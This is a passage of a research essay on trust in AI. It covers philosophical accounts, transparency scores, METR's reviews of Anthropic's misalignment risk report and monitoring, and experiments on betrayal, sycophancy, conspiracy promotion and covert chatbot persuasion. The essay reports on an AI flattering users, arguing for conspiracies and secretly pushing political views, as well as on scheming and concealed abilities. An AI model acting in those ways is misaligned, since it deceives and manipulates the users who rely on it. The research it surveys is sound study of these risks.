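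In Technology and Society's *AI vs "AI"*, Lewis, Marsh and Pitt point out that the people who market AI as trustworthy often also say that its creators can't control it once it is released. They call this an unacceptable attempt to evade responsibility. Lewis and Marsh also consider it human exceptionalism to deny AI any agency, so they evidently see no conflict between crediting a system with agency and holding its maker accountable. Their view is reasonable, since an employer often has to pay when a delivery driver has an accident on the job, even though the driver is fully an agent.

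The charge is that companies want to blame their software for harm and that the word "trust" helps them do so. The motive is easy to believe when a company faces a large damages claim, but the evidence Viehoff cites gives some reason to doubt that the word helps. If Vanneste and Puranam are right that perceived agency moves users' judgement from the maker to the system, a warm voice and a human name may protect a company better than the phrase "trustworthy AI" in a policy document. Courts can look past both, and people who have sued over harm have sued companies rather than chatbots.

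### Trusting the people behind the system

The main reply to the argument from harm is that people who say they trust or distrust AI are really talking about the individuals and institutions that develop, deploy and use it. Philosophers call this a reductive account. Sutrop's *Should We Trust Artificial Intelligence?* defended it in 2019, in response to guidelines published that year by the European Commission's expert group. The guidelines said that people would fully benefit from AI only if they could trust the technology. On Sutrop's account, users can rely on the software, but its makers have the duty to ensure that it meets users' expectations. If so, there are people and institutions who must answer for the harm AI causes.

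Durán and Pozzi object that many AI systems learn and adapt, so engineers can't always foresee the behaviour that a user experiences as a breach of trust. This seems a better objection to blaming the engineers than to holding the company responsible. The owner of a tiger can't predict whom it will bite but knows that tigers bite. Similarly, a company that releases a chatbot knowing that it sometimes invents facts takes a foreseeable risk with other people's interests, even if nobody could predict which facts it would invent.

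It is harder to say whether a large company can be trustworthy in the sense the reply requires. Pepijn Al thinks people can trust institutions, but only if the institutions respond to that trust. On his view, a hospital whose staff were indifferent to their patients' trust would not be trustworthy even if it delivered perfect care. An AI company with hundreds of millions of users knows almost none of them, and it may respond only to lawsuits and lost sales, like the shopkeeper in Baier's example, whom customers rely on but don't trust.

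Manzini and colleagues describe a more modest attitude, which some philosophers call confidence. A patient who knows nothing about the staff's motives can still be confident in a hospital because of the laws, certificates and professional norms that govern it. On this reasoning, people dealing with a party that may have competing interests should have guarantees that reduce the need for trust. Such guarantees would meet much of the argument from harm, because compensation is just as useful to an injured person if the company pays it only because the law requires it.

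McIntyre, Conover and Russo (2025), in *A Network Approach to Public Trust in Generative AI*, think that even focusing on the company and its regulators is too narrow. They argue that generative AI has become an active participant in social life, because it can imitate human communication and adds to what people collectively know. In their view, public trust in it emerges from interactions across a large and precarious network, including politicians, news organisations, universities and government bodies that have no part in building AI. They conclude that policymakers who want trustworthy AI must first fight the "post-truth" crisis in politics and restore public trust in democratic institutions.

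The network view is a plausible account of where public trust comes from. It is less helpful to someone with a complaint, because the more participants share in producing trust, the easier it is for each to blame the others. It also seems wrong to put the repair of democracy first, since a regulator can require a company to fix a dangerous medical chatbot while public debate is still in a bad state. But the network view does identify a weakness in any scheme of guarantees, which is that a certificate reassures only people who trust its issuer.

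### Competence and alignment

Manzini and colleagues, who worked for Google and its AI laboratory Google DeepMind, give the most detailed version of the reply. They distinguish trust in the assistant from trust in its developer, and say that users expect competence and alignment from each. Competence means having the skills to do what one is supposed to do. Alignment means fitting the user's values and interests, and it combines what Mayer and colleagues called integrity and benevolence. The table gives an example of how each expectation can fail, based on cases in the paper.

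| Target of trust | Failure of competence | Failure of alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant | It can't safely carry out one step in a long task and causes an accident | It misreads an instruction and pursues something the user doesn't want |
| Developer | It builds a product to help people live independently without consulting them or experts in their care | It designs a travel assistant to favour airlines and hotels that have paid for access |

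On this account, an assistant deserves trust only if it is competent and aligned. That requires a developer with the skill, motives and commitments to build such an assistant. According to the paper, users can trust an assistant too little as well as too much. A user who remembers an older version may underestimate an assistant whose latest update lets it make payments or imitate the user's voice on the phone.

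Users can't inspect most of this, so Manzini and colleagues ask for evidence at three levels. At the design level, developers should test assistants throughout development and study how real people respond to them, including whether human-like features give users false ideas. A friendly manner may be fine in a tutor if it encourages a child to practise calculus without exaggerating what the tutor can do. Developers can also have an agent pause so the user can review its actions and authorise the next ones.

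Good design alone isn't enough, partly because assistants will meet situations that no developer imagined. Two of them might compete for the same concert tickets on behalf of different users, for example. Developers will also hold intimate information about their users, and good software doesn't guarantee that they will use that information well. So the second level is the organisation. A company can publish its framework for assessing risks, set up testing teams independent of the people building the product, and monitor the product after release. Above all, it can make claims precise enough for others to disprove. The paper mentions cigarette makers and Volkswagen's emissions scandal as cases in which companies betrayed customers' trust, or appeared to.

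The third level is outside governance by regulators, auditors, standards bodies and civil society groups. It is necessary because companies have commercial aims that may conflict with users' interests, and sometimes have legitimate reasons for secrecy. Manzini and colleagues cite the observation that a company can improve its reputation as soon as it makes a commitment, but often faces few concrete consequences for breaking it. This level matters most to someone who has been harmed, because design and internal practice can make harm less likely, but only an outside body can force an unwilling company to compensate that person.

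It can still be unclear which company is responsible when one builds the underlying model and another turns it into an assistant. The first controls the model but can't anticipate every use of it, while the second chose the use but may have no access to the model. Manzini and colleagues call this the problem of "many hands". Suppose a flaw would cause $10 million of harm and cost $6 million to fix. A single company that had to pay for all the harm would fix it. If two companies each expected to pay half, neither would save money by fixing it alone, because it would spend $6 million to avoid paying $5 million. They could agree to share the cost, but only if they both knew about the flaw and expected someone to hold them to account.

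Manzini and colleagues also claim that the more evidence people have that a system meets their expectations, the less they need to trust anyone. They accept that some uncertainty will always remain with systems this complex, and that companies would have to communicate technical documents effectively to the public. So whether the reply works in practice depends on how much evidence companies provide and who gets to see it.

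### What companies disclose

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) scores the developers of large general-purpose models out of 100 for how much they disclose. It is the third edition of an annual index from a team that includes Stanford researchers. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40, though part of that fall may come from a change of method. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* says this edition was the first to update the original indicators, and the researchers also scored Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI for the first time. Meta, which had been scored before, fell from 60 to 31, but it was also scored on the updated indicators.

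The level of the scores is more informative than the trend. Companies were most secretive about their training data, the computing power they used for training, and what happens once people start using their models. Outsiders would need that last kind of information to study harm from dependence. Without a company's usage data, they can't easily find out how many people talk to its chatbot for hours a day or what happens to them.

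Companies' scores also vary widely around the average. Stanford University (2025) describes three groups among the 13, with scores of around 75, 35 and 15, and IBM at the top. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* reports that, on questions about how companies build their models, the four that sell to other businesses averaged around five times as many points as the nine that wholly or partly serve consumers. Business customers can demand documents before they sign a contract, but people who download a chatbot lack that bargaining power. As a result, the people least able to investigate a company tend to deal with the more secretive ones.

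The index measures only how open a company is, and a company can be open about a careless process. Its scores also go out of date quickly. Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025) scored models such as OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 4, which both companies have since replaced. Seven companies submitted reports about their own models, and the researchers compiled the reports for the other six, including Anthropic.

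### What outside reviewers can see

Anthropic has since addressed one kind of risk at length. Its *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe through misalignment, meaning that they pursue aims their developers didn't intend. Anthropic thinks that its models are unlikely to be concealing strong abilities, that they are very unlikely to have severe and pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed, and that safeguards would probably limit much of the remaining harm. The report also contains a review of this assessment by Claude, which may catch mistakes but isn't independent, since Claude is Anthropic's own model.

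A commentary for security specialists, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), notes that Anthropic raised its rating of this risk from "very low" to "low". The company also disclosed a previously overlooked eleven-month gap in a classifier relevant to chemical and biological risks. The disclosure counts in favour of Anthropic's honesty, but it also shows that a company can be wrong about its own safeguards for nearly a year, and that 186 pages of documentation are little use to an ordinary customer unless someone competent checks them.

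METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models and their risks, did check them. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) gave METR's view in October. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low as of July 2026, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and less because of the company's safeguards or its training of the models to behave well. METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples left out of the public version also led METR to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

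In Manzini and colleagues' terms, this reassurance comes mainly from a limit on the assistant's competence, and much less from evidence about its alignment. A bank manager might leave a clerk alone with the safe because the clerk could never work out the combination, without knowing whether the clerk is honest. The reassurance will also weaken as models become more capable. Because it concerns catastrophes, it provides almost no evidence about whether a chatbot gives safe advice about medicines or quietly favours a business partner.

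Jurkovic and colleagues describe the review as relatively lightweight and based solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto publication or redact any part. It redacted nothing, and METR made only minor changes after hearing Anthropic's comments. An unused veto does no harm to the review in question, but if METR had published nothing, the public could not have known whether it had found nothing worrying or something very worrying.

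METR had much more access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examines how far AI is speeding up the company's own research. This time Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help rival developers. METR could share its main conclusions about risk and describe what was missing. The reviewers therefore learned more than in the earlier review, but readers had to take more on trust. When only an auditor sees the evidence, readers have to trust the auditor instead of the company, whereas Manzini and colleagues hoped that published evidence would remove the need for trust.

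In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026), the newsletter writer SE Gyges thinks METR can't be relied on for that. The piece responds to a promise by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to give outside evaluators such as METR ongoing access similar to employees'. Gyges argues that METR has too few staff, has no authority that Anthropic couldn't revoke, and isn't independent enough. METR says that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges suggests that an accountant with ties that close would probably have to withdraw from an audit.

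METR's record is some evidence against the fear that such ties will make it uncritical. It published its criticisms of the misalignment section a month after Gyges wrote. In November, METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risk was low, but thought Anthropic's models had plausibly crossed the company's own early-warning threshold. Earlier in the year, METR (2026) had found that part of Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion, and then issued an updated review that anticipated changes to the report. So outside criticism can be frank and have some effect. Gyges's point about authority still stands, because METR can tell the public that a safety case is inadequate but can't stop a company from releasing the model.

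In the passage SE Gyges quotes, Amodei proposes that every leading AI company admit outside evaluators on similar terms, and cites the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks as a precedent. The evaluators' usefulness would depend on what they may see and publish, and on whether a company can dismiss them for findings it dislikes. An audit doesn't compensate anyone, but a published one could help an injured person show that a company knew about a danger.

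### Healthy distrust

Even thorough audits might leave some people with good reason to be wary. *Healthy distrust in AI systems* (Paaßen, Alpsancar and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical health insurer that uses a program to estimate people's risk of various illnesses, then raises premiums or refuses cover based on the results. Even if independent agencies had certified the program in every respect, customers could reasonably distrust it because the insurer has a financial incentive to overestimate their risks, whether or not it had ever done so. They might also believe that no machine should make such a decision.

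The example shows a gap in the reply that trust belongs to the people behind the system. Even if the developer is honest and the program accurate, the business using it may have interests opposed to those of the person being assessed. That person may not have chosen to rely on AI. Paaßen and colleagues borrow the sociologist Niklas Luhmann's distinction between risk, a possible loss that follows from one's own decision, and danger, a possible loss that comes from outside. The insurer takes a risk when it adopts the program, but its customers face a danger. Luhmann connects trust only with risk, so on his view it makes no sense to ask these customers to trust the program. The argument from harm needs to cover them too, because they are vulnerable without having trusted anyone.

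Paaßen and colleagues use "healthy distrust" to mean a careful or negative attitude, partly reasoned and partly felt, towards a particular use of AI in a particular social setting. This differs from refusing to use AI because it is directed at a practice rather than the technology. The same customer might be glad to have her own doctor use the program to decide which check-ups she needs. She can also trust a system for the tasks its developers trained it to do while distrusting it for others. Healthy distrust is meant to give people time to learn about a proposed use, argue about it and make an informed decision, which may be to go ahead with it. The paper presents this distrust as a way to establish the conditions for meaningful trust.

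People can't always refuse to use AI. An employer may require staff to follow a program's results, and someone applying for welfare may have no other way to apply. People in that position can still distrust the system and look for mistakes. Pepijn Al denies that anyone can trust AI, but he thinks it would be unwise to reject useful systems for that reason. He wants people to rely on these systems and hold their developers and the organisations that use them responsible.

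Distrust also has drawbacks. The psychological research that Paaßen and colleagues review suggests that distrustful people do better than trusting ones in unusual situations, where routine strategies fail, and are more alert to false information. But they are also more inclined to disbelieve what is true. Manzini and colleagues add that distrust may be concentrated among older people and communities that technology has harmed before. If these groups avoid good systems, existing inequalities could grow.

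Healthy distrust has to rest on something the person has reason to trust. A doctor can doubt a program's diagnosis because it conflicts with her experience of the disease, and a computer scientist with no medical training can doubt it after noticing a flaw in how the program handled the image. Reports of racial bias can also justify doubt. People who know little about a subject have less to base their distrust on, and they often need advice the most. The definition also includes unease that people can't yet put into words, so it can be hard to tell healthy distrust from prejudice at the time.

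Paaßen and colleagues consider the objection that institutions can't wait for everyone to get over their doubts. They answer that the record of discrimination, surveillance and data theft involving AI justifies some delay. Whether it does depends on the case. Delaying an insurer's scoring program for a year probably hurts few people, but delaying an accurate cancer test could lead to deaths. They also admit that individual distrust achieves little where people can't act on it, and that such cases may need institutions or regulation. For example, a welfare applicant who rightly suspects that a program has misjudged her claim needs an official who can overturn the decision.

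## Experiments with people

Much of the argument about betrayal and harm depends on how people behave. Vanneste and Puranam predict that people will fear betrayal more from a system that seems to have agency, and Schneier warns that a company could use a chatbot as a double agent against the people who trust it. Experimenters can test such predictions by randomly assigning people to different conditions and comparing their behavior. The experiments on betrayal have mostly used lotteries and simple algorithms, while those on flattery, medical advice and persuasion have used generative AI.

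### The price of betrayal

Bohnet and Zeckhauser (2004), in *Trust, risk and betrayal*, wanted to know whether trusting a stranger is the same as taking a bet with the same odds. They recruited 145 students in the Boston area and gave each of them a part in one of three games. In the trust game, 31 students had to decide whether to trust an anonymous partner:

1. The first player can take a safe option, which pays both players $10, or leave the outcome to the partner.
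2. The partner says in advance what they would do if trusted. They can choose $15 for each player, or $22 for themselves and $8 for the first player.
3. Meanwhile, the first player states how likely an even split would have to be before they would give up the safe $10. This is their minimum acceptable probability.
4. The experimenters count how many partners in the room chose the even split. If the share is at least as high as the first player's figure, that player's own partner decides the outcome. Otherwise both players get $10.

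The first players had no reason to exaggerate their figure, because it couldn't change what the partners had chosen, and setting it too high could only keep them out of a gamble they would have liked to take.

A player who cares only about the average payoff should accept the gamble when 15*p* + 8(1 − *p*) is at least 10, where *p* is the chance of receiving 15. This requires *p* to be at least 2/7, or about 29%. Nine of the 31 partners, also about 29%, chose the even split.

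In the other two games, the experimenters replaced the partner's decision with a draw from 100 marbles, 29 of them white. In one game, the draw affected only the player. In the other, a passive partner received the same sums as in the trust game. That game matters because a player might dislike getting $8 while somebody else gets $22, whatever the cause.

On average, students required a 54% chance of the good outcome when a partner decided, but only 32% when the marbles determined the outcome and a passive partner stood to gain. If students valued money in proportion to its amount, someone who required 32% was treating the bad outcome as if it paid $7.65, close to the real $8, while someone who required 54% was treating it as if it paid only $4.13. The difference implies that, on average, being betrayed was as bad for them as losing about $3.50.

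The gap might have other causes, such as students disliking giving up control to another person or having to judge a stranger's character. Bohnet and Zeckhauser couldn't rule out these explanations with their own data, so they pointed to experiments in which employers paid to punish untrustworthy workers, which looks more like resentment than a wish for control. *Betrayal Aversion* (Bohnet, Greig and colleagues, 2008) later reported the same reluctance to depend on a person in Brazil, China, Oman, Switzerland, Turkey and the United States.

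Butler and Miller (2014), in *Social Risk*, tested the control explanation directly. They gave 158 students in Milan the same game, with the payoffs in euros, and added two kinds of partner. One picked a cell from a row of 17 without knowing there was a game. The other knew the payoffs but had to choose without seeing which cells held which outcome. The table shows the average chance of a good outcome that students required in both experiments.

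| Who or what determined the outcome | Boston | Milan |
|---|---|---|
| A partner who knew the payoffs and could choose between them | 54% | 54% |
| A random draw that also set a partner's payoff | 32% | 47% |
| A random draw that affected only the player | 37% | not tested |
| A partner who didn't know there was a game | not tested | 50% |
| A partner who knew the payoffs but chose blindly | not tested | 37% |

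The extra chance that students demanded from a knowing partner was much smaller in Milan than in Boston, and only just statistically significant. The Milan students were also more willing to depend on a partner who chose blindly than on a random draw. If people simply hated handing control to another human, they should have avoided that partner too. Butler and Miller conclude that people demand better odds when the other party has opposing interests and is competent to pursue them. Their evidence on awareness is weaker, because the four-point gap between the knowing and the unaware partner could easily be due to chance.

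This bears on the theory of perceived agency, because in these games ability made a partner threatening when the partner also stood to gain from the player's loss. Users may therefore have little fear that a chatbot that seems very clever will betray them, unless they also believe that it, or the company behind it, gains at their expense.

### Machines in the partner's place

In *Rage Against the Machine or Humans?*, Delle Foglie, Papa and Spagnolo (2025) ran a trust game in which the trusted party was either a person or a machine that reproduced human choices with the same probabilities, and so was as likely to let a player down. The researchers confirmed that replacing the person with the machine did not change participants' beliefs about others' behaviour or their attitude to ambiguity (risks with unknown odds).

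Participants still trusted the humans less than the machine. Software that reads emotions from facial expressions also detected more anger in participants when they were deciding whether to trust a person. Since the odds and the beliefs were the same, the difference fits the idea that people expect betrayal by a human to hurt more. But the machine only copied the odds of human behaviour and was not generative AI. The experiment also compared a machine with a person, not a plain machine with a lifelike one, and people differ from machines in many ways besides agency, such as being able to use the money they win by cheating.

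*Till Tech Do Us Part*, a study of financial advice that examined whether people are averse to betrayal by an algorithm, reached a similar result. Kormylo (2023) explains the design in *A Jagged Little Pill*, a dissertation that includes the same study. Participants invested in a risky asset over 40 rounds. In each round they could choose the amount themselves or follow an adviser, whom the researchers presented as either a human or an algorithm. Both advisers gave the same advice because it came from the same formula.

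After ten rounds, the researchers warned some participants that the adviser would occasionally make a choice that served its own interests. They warned others about accidental errors and gave the rest no new warning. A self-interested choice was as likely to raise the participant's return as to lower it, so someone who cared only about money had no reason to avoid the disloyal adviser. The warning about self-interest nevertheless reduced people's use of the human adviser by 16%, and their earnings fell by 20% as a result. The same warning about the algorithm had no such effect, and neither did the warning about accidental errors.

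Kormylo repeated the experiment with students at a Virginia Tech laboratory that bans deception, so the students had more reason to believe the warnings. Use of the human adviser fell by 12%, though that estimate was less certain. The effect was again weaker for the algorithm.

Kormylo had predicted that people would show some betrayal aversion towards the algorithm, partly because only 32.6% of participants in the airbag study chose the safer airbag. It is odd that people fear betrayal by an airbag but not by a disloyal financial program. The reason may be that an airbag exists to protect its owner's life, while the program's disloyalty cost its users nothing on average.

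PsyPost's *Knowing an AI is involved ruins human trust in social games* (2026) reports a seemingly contrary result from an experiment with generative AI. Participants played five economic games, and they were less trusting and less cooperative when they knew that the other person's decision came from ChatGPT. Both players lost money as a result. In the Stag Hunt, for example, two players do best if they both hunt the stag, but a player who hunts it alone gets nothing. Participants who expected ChatGPT not to cooperate settled for a hare more often.

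The two sets of results can both be right, because people may withhold trust either when they think a good outcome is unlikely or when they expect a bad one to be especially painful. Delle Foglie and colleagues kept beliefs about the odds equal, so the lower trust in humans suggests that participants expected betrayal by a human to hurt more. According to PsyPost, participants expected ChatGPT to be selfish and less fair than a human. That expectation would be enough to make them cautious even if betrayal by a machine didn't hurt at all. Some may also have resented the person who had handed the decision to a chatbot.

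### Trust in the maker and broken promises

People's trust in a company can carry over to its products. *Relationship Between Trust in the Artificial Intelligence Creator and Trust in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Saffarizadeh, Keil and Maruping, 2024) reports four randomised experiments on when this happens. Trust carried over more strongly when the creator could steer the system, and less strongly when users could steer it or when it acted autonomously.

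The result for autonomy supports Vanneste and Puranam's claim that perceived agency shifts judgement from the maker to the system. But letting users steer the system had the same effect, and a system that does whatever its user says hardly seems to have more agency. The link may weaken because the maker has less control over the system, whether or not the system seems like an agent.

This finding is about the connection between two kinds of trust, so it doesn't show whether autonomy makes people trust a system more or less overall. Saffarizadeh and colleagues also write about AI systems in general, and people may see the maker's influence more or less clearly in a chatbot than in a program that scores loan applications.

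A broken promise can damage trust in a system even if the system never seemed to have a mind. In *When Talk and Walk Diverge*, Ghasemaghaei (2026) gave 349 employees a scenario about a hiring decision. When the AI's recommendation contradicted the organisation's stated hiring policy, the employees felt more strongly that the organisation had broken an unwritten promise to them. This feeling lowered their trust in the AI's integrity and made them less inclined to follow its recommendation. The reaction was stronger when the organisation had said it was committed to diversity than when it had said it would put performance first.

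This fits Hawley's account of trust well, since people reacted to a breach of a declared commitment. They also held the breach against the AI, although the AI had declared no commitment.

Unexpectedly, when employees saw the AI as less opaque, their trust in its integrity was more likely to lead them to rely on it, but they also reacted more strongly to a broken promise. Perhaps people who think they understand how a system works see a contradiction as deliberate, while others assume it is a glitch. If so, openness would increase reliance on a company's AI when the company keeps its promises, but also make people angrier when it breaks one. However, Ghasemaghaei relied on employees' existing perceptions of opacity. Those who saw AI as less opaque may have differed in other ways that affected their reactions, such as knowing more about the technology. The scenario also involved a system that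 recommends job candidates, and people may react differently to a chatbot they talk to every day.

### Does seeming agency bring fear of betrayal?

These experiments give good evidence that people dislike being betrayed by other people, and some evidence that they mind less when a machine lets them down. Both findings fit the theory that fear of betrayal grows with perceived agency, but they fit equally well with the view that people don't fear betrayal by software at all, however lifelike it is.

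A better test would put a chatbot in the partner's place in Bohnet and Zeckhauser's game. Some participants would play with a chatbot that seemed like a plain tool, some with one that seemed to think and plan, and some with a lottery, with the same odds in all three. If people required a 32% chance of a good outcome with the lottery and the plain tool but 45% with the chatbot that seemed to think, that would be good evidence for the theory. If they required 32% with all three, there would be little reason to expect betrayal aversion to matter for AI. Butler and Miller's results suggest also telling some participants that the chatbot's maker profits when they lose, and others that it doesn't.

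Until someone runs a test like that, the theory's claim about where users direct their judgement has better support than its claim about fear. Little experimental evidence supports making a chatbot less lifelike to calm users' fear of betrayal, although there may be other good reasons to do it.

### Explanations and false confidence

If fear of betrayal doesn't make people cautious with machines, they need another way to tell when to be cautious. Irlenbusch reviews experiments on the information people receive about AI, and judges that information by whether it helps them calibrate their trust.

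Explanations of how a system works have a mixed record on this measure. In an experiment by Schmidt and colleagues, people classified film reviews with help from a program that highlighted keywords and showed how confident it was. Seeing this information could reduce their trust when the program's logic looked strange. But a program can be accurate for reasons that look strange, so people may have been judging whether its logic matched their own, which is a poor test of accuracy. Dargnies and colleagues explained to people how a hiring algorithm weighted applicants' characteristics, but this did not increase acceptance of it.

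Evidence about results seems to work better. Filiz and colleagues found that people became less averse to a forecasting algorithm as they used it and received feedback on its performance. In the hiring research, managers delegated more decisions to the algorithm after receiving feedback on their own mistakes. They had been comparing it with an inflated estimate of their own skill at recruitment. These results give some support to Baron's view that experience of a system's performance can provide much of what people expect from explanations. However, they come from algorithms with a narrow task and a measurable result, and few chatbot users receive comparable feedback after each conversation.

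Telling people they are dealing with AI does less to calibrate their trust. In a field experiment on a truck-sharing platform, Xu and colleagues had a voice chatbot announce at the start of a call that it was an AI. Drivers' response rate fell by 11%, although the announcement gave them no information about how good the service was. In other settings, a label doesn't make people careful enough. Leib and colleagues found that people followed AI advice that encouraged dishonesty to a similar extent whether or not they knew it came from an AI.

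Irlenbusch thinks information can create false confidence when it makes a system seem better without showing that it is. On the truck platform, vocal fillers such as "um" and "er" softened drivers' reactions to learning that the caller was an AI because they made it seem more socially present, but they did not make it more accurate. A displayed score can have a similar effect if users fix on it and adjust too little when they have reason to doubt it. An explanation is most useful when people can act on it, for example by learning which cases the system handles badly or what they could challenge.

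The survey also gives a reason to be careful with experiments that measure trust by whether people hand a decision to a machine, since people may do so to escape blame. Feier and colleagues found that people who had delegated a task to a machine that failed were treated more leniently than people who had failed at the task themselves, and delegating to a human gave no comparable protection. Hüholt and Szech found that when moral choices had real consequences for donations, participants delegated them to AI more often than to another person. Conversely, people may refuse to delegate because they like to be in charge. Ivanova-Stenzel found that participants made too little use of both human and AI agents, even when those agents were demonstrably better than they were. Delegation rates alone might therefore overstate trust in AI when people want to escape blame and understate it when they want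 to stay in charge.

### Flattery and medical advice

A user's satisfaction is a poor guide to whether trusting a chatbot benefits them. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (2026), Myra Cheng and colleagues studied what happens when people discuss personal conflicts with a chatbot that tends to side with them. Their preregistered experiments involved more than 1,600 people. In one, participants discussed a real dispute from their lives with a language model that was either sycophantic or not.

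People who talked to the sycophantic model became more convinced that they were in the right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated its answers more highly, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again. The experiments measured what people said they would do shortly after the conversation, so they don't show how often flattery ends friendships. Still, companies have an incentive to give people more of what they rate highly, and doing so may worsen people's judgement while increasing their trust in the chatbot. People recognised this danger in 2025, when an update made OpenAI's GPT-4o excessively flattering.

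*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 3,996 Americans. Each participant discussed a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a language model that the researchers had told to argue either for or against it. The models could substantially raise or lower average belief. Participants whose model argued for the theory rated the model as more informative and more collaborative, and reported greater trust in AI, than those whose model argued against it.

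These participants had no way of knowing that the researchers had allowed the model to lie. Even so, the result weakens the hope that users will notice deception and withdraw their trust, at least within a single conversation. However, when the researchers told a model to use only accurate information, it became much less effective at promoting conspiracies, and GPT-5.2 almost entirely refused to promote them. A later correction could also reverse the damage.

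People can also get poor results from a system that can produce the right answer. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, also published in 2026, Andrew Bean and colleagues gave 1,298 people in the UK descriptions of medical situations. The participants had to identify a condition that might explain the symptoms and decide what to do, such as calling an ambulance or seeing a doctor in the next few days. The researchers randomly assigned them to use one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or any source they would normally use at home.

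When the researchers gave the ten situations directly to the models, the models named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time and chose the right action 56.3% of the time. People working with the same models named a relevant condition less than 34.5% of the time and chose the right action less than 44.2% of the time. On both measures they did no better than people without an assigned model. Users often left out important details, and they didn't always recognise the right suggestion in a model's reply.

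The three models are now old, and a current one may be better at asking the questions a doctor would ask. The participants were also reading about imaginary patients, and someone with real chest pain might describe it more fully. Still, the gap of about 60 percentage points between the models alone and the people using them shows a problem with trusting a model on its track record. Testing a model by itself doesn't measure how reliable a conversation will be when half of it comes from a worried patient at home who doesn't know which symptoms matter.

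### Persuasion in the open

There is little doubt that generative AI can persuade people when it tries openly. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) analysed 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. The AI systems were more persuasive than professional canvassers and world championship debaters, even when the humans chose their own issues, prepared in advance and could win £1,000. The AI systems were also nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations for Save the Children.

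Much of the AI systems' advantage seems to have come from speed and volume, because they could produce more relevant information than a human opponent had time to type. After coaching, the human experts could match an AI that was limited to human speed and message length.

People's beliefs about AI may also make them less resistant to its arguments. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes studies in which participants discussed a matter of opinion, such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening. The researchers told some that their partner was an AI and others that it was another participant. In fact, a language model wrote all the replies and argued against the participant's view. People who thought they were talking to an AI argued back less and were persuaded more.

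Many people said that AI couldn't hold a real opinion, or that somebody had hard-coded its position, so they saw little point in trying to change its mind. Vanneste and Puranam associate such low perceived agency with less fear of betrayal. Tomaino's results suggest that it can also make people easier to influence, because they don't bother to defend their views against something they don't see as an opponent.

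### Eight weeks with a hidden agenda

In all these experiments, the researchers arranged the conversations and chose the topics. A company with a hidden agenda would have to wait for a suitable moment in conversations that its users had started for other reasons. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, built their own chatbot service to test persuasion under those conditions.

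The researchers had registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota use the chatbot for four weeks, during which their average trust in it rose slightly. They then randomly assigned 3,160 of these voters to three groups for eight more weeks. The first group used an ordinary chatbot. The second used a chatbot secretly instructed to argue against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject would fit naturally into the conversation. The third used the ordinary chatbot for eight weeks and then had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

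Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, a measure of change relative to how widely opinions vary. The open conversation moved it by 0.36, about ten times as much. When the researchers treated a question about a $1,500 monthly payment as a ballot, the covert chatbot shifted 1% of votes in its direction and the open conversation shifted 21%. The plausible range for the covert effect on votes ran from −1.6 to 3.7 points, so there may have been no effect.

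One reason is that the covert chatbot had few chances to discuss basic income. After five weeks, only a third of its users had seen any mention of the topic, even though the researchers had picked it because it connects with everyday subjects such as jobs and money. They then added economic news and suggested conversation topics for all three groups, which brought the share to 60%. Overall, the chatbot raised the subject in about 3.4% of conversations.

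The researchers could estimate how much this rarity mattered. Being assigned to the covert chatbot raised the share of people who met its argument at least once by 51 percentage points. Dividing the average effect by 0.51 gives the effect on those people, about twice as large. The table compares this estimate with the others.

| Who received the persuasion | Shift in opinion (standard deviations) |
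|---|---|
| Everyone with the covert chatbot | 0.034 |
| Those who met its argument because of the assignment | 0.068 |
| The same, where an opening had come up in the last 24 hours | 0.14 |
| Everyone assigned to one open conversation | 0.36 |

Rarity therefore explains only part of the difference. The chatbot's covert arguments for basic income were also short, with a median of 54 words per conversation, against 212 when it argued openly. Repetition didn't seem to help either, since users whose habits gave the chatbot more than twice as many chances to argue were no more persuaded than the rest.

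Some of the remaining gap is probably due to timing. People in the open group answered the questions immediately after their conversation, while users of the covert chatbot might have last seen one of its arguments weeks earlier. In a separate test on the same service, the researchers paid participants to discuss social media with a chatbot that secretly favoured it. These conversations moved opinion by 0.168 standard deviations at first and 0.101 three weeks later. The estimate for people with a recent opening, in the third row of the table, also fits this explanation, although Velez and colleagues warn against treating it as causal because it depends on what participants chose to talk about.

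Users of the covert chatbot were slightly more likely than the others to say that it was biased or trying to persuade them, and less willing to recommend it or keep using it. Velez and colleagues see this as a commercial cost that would discourage companies from deploying such a chatbot. But the differences were only about 0.13 points on a five-point scale, and these users trusted the chatbot about as much as the others did and sent it about as many messages. A company might well accept a penalty of that size if it had a strong enough motive.

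Covert persuasion had a larger estimated effect on people who already trusted the chatbot than on those who didn't (0.060 versus 0.021). The difference could be due to chance, so the experiment doesn't settle whether trusting users are easier to manipulate.

### Are hidden agendas as powerful as feared?

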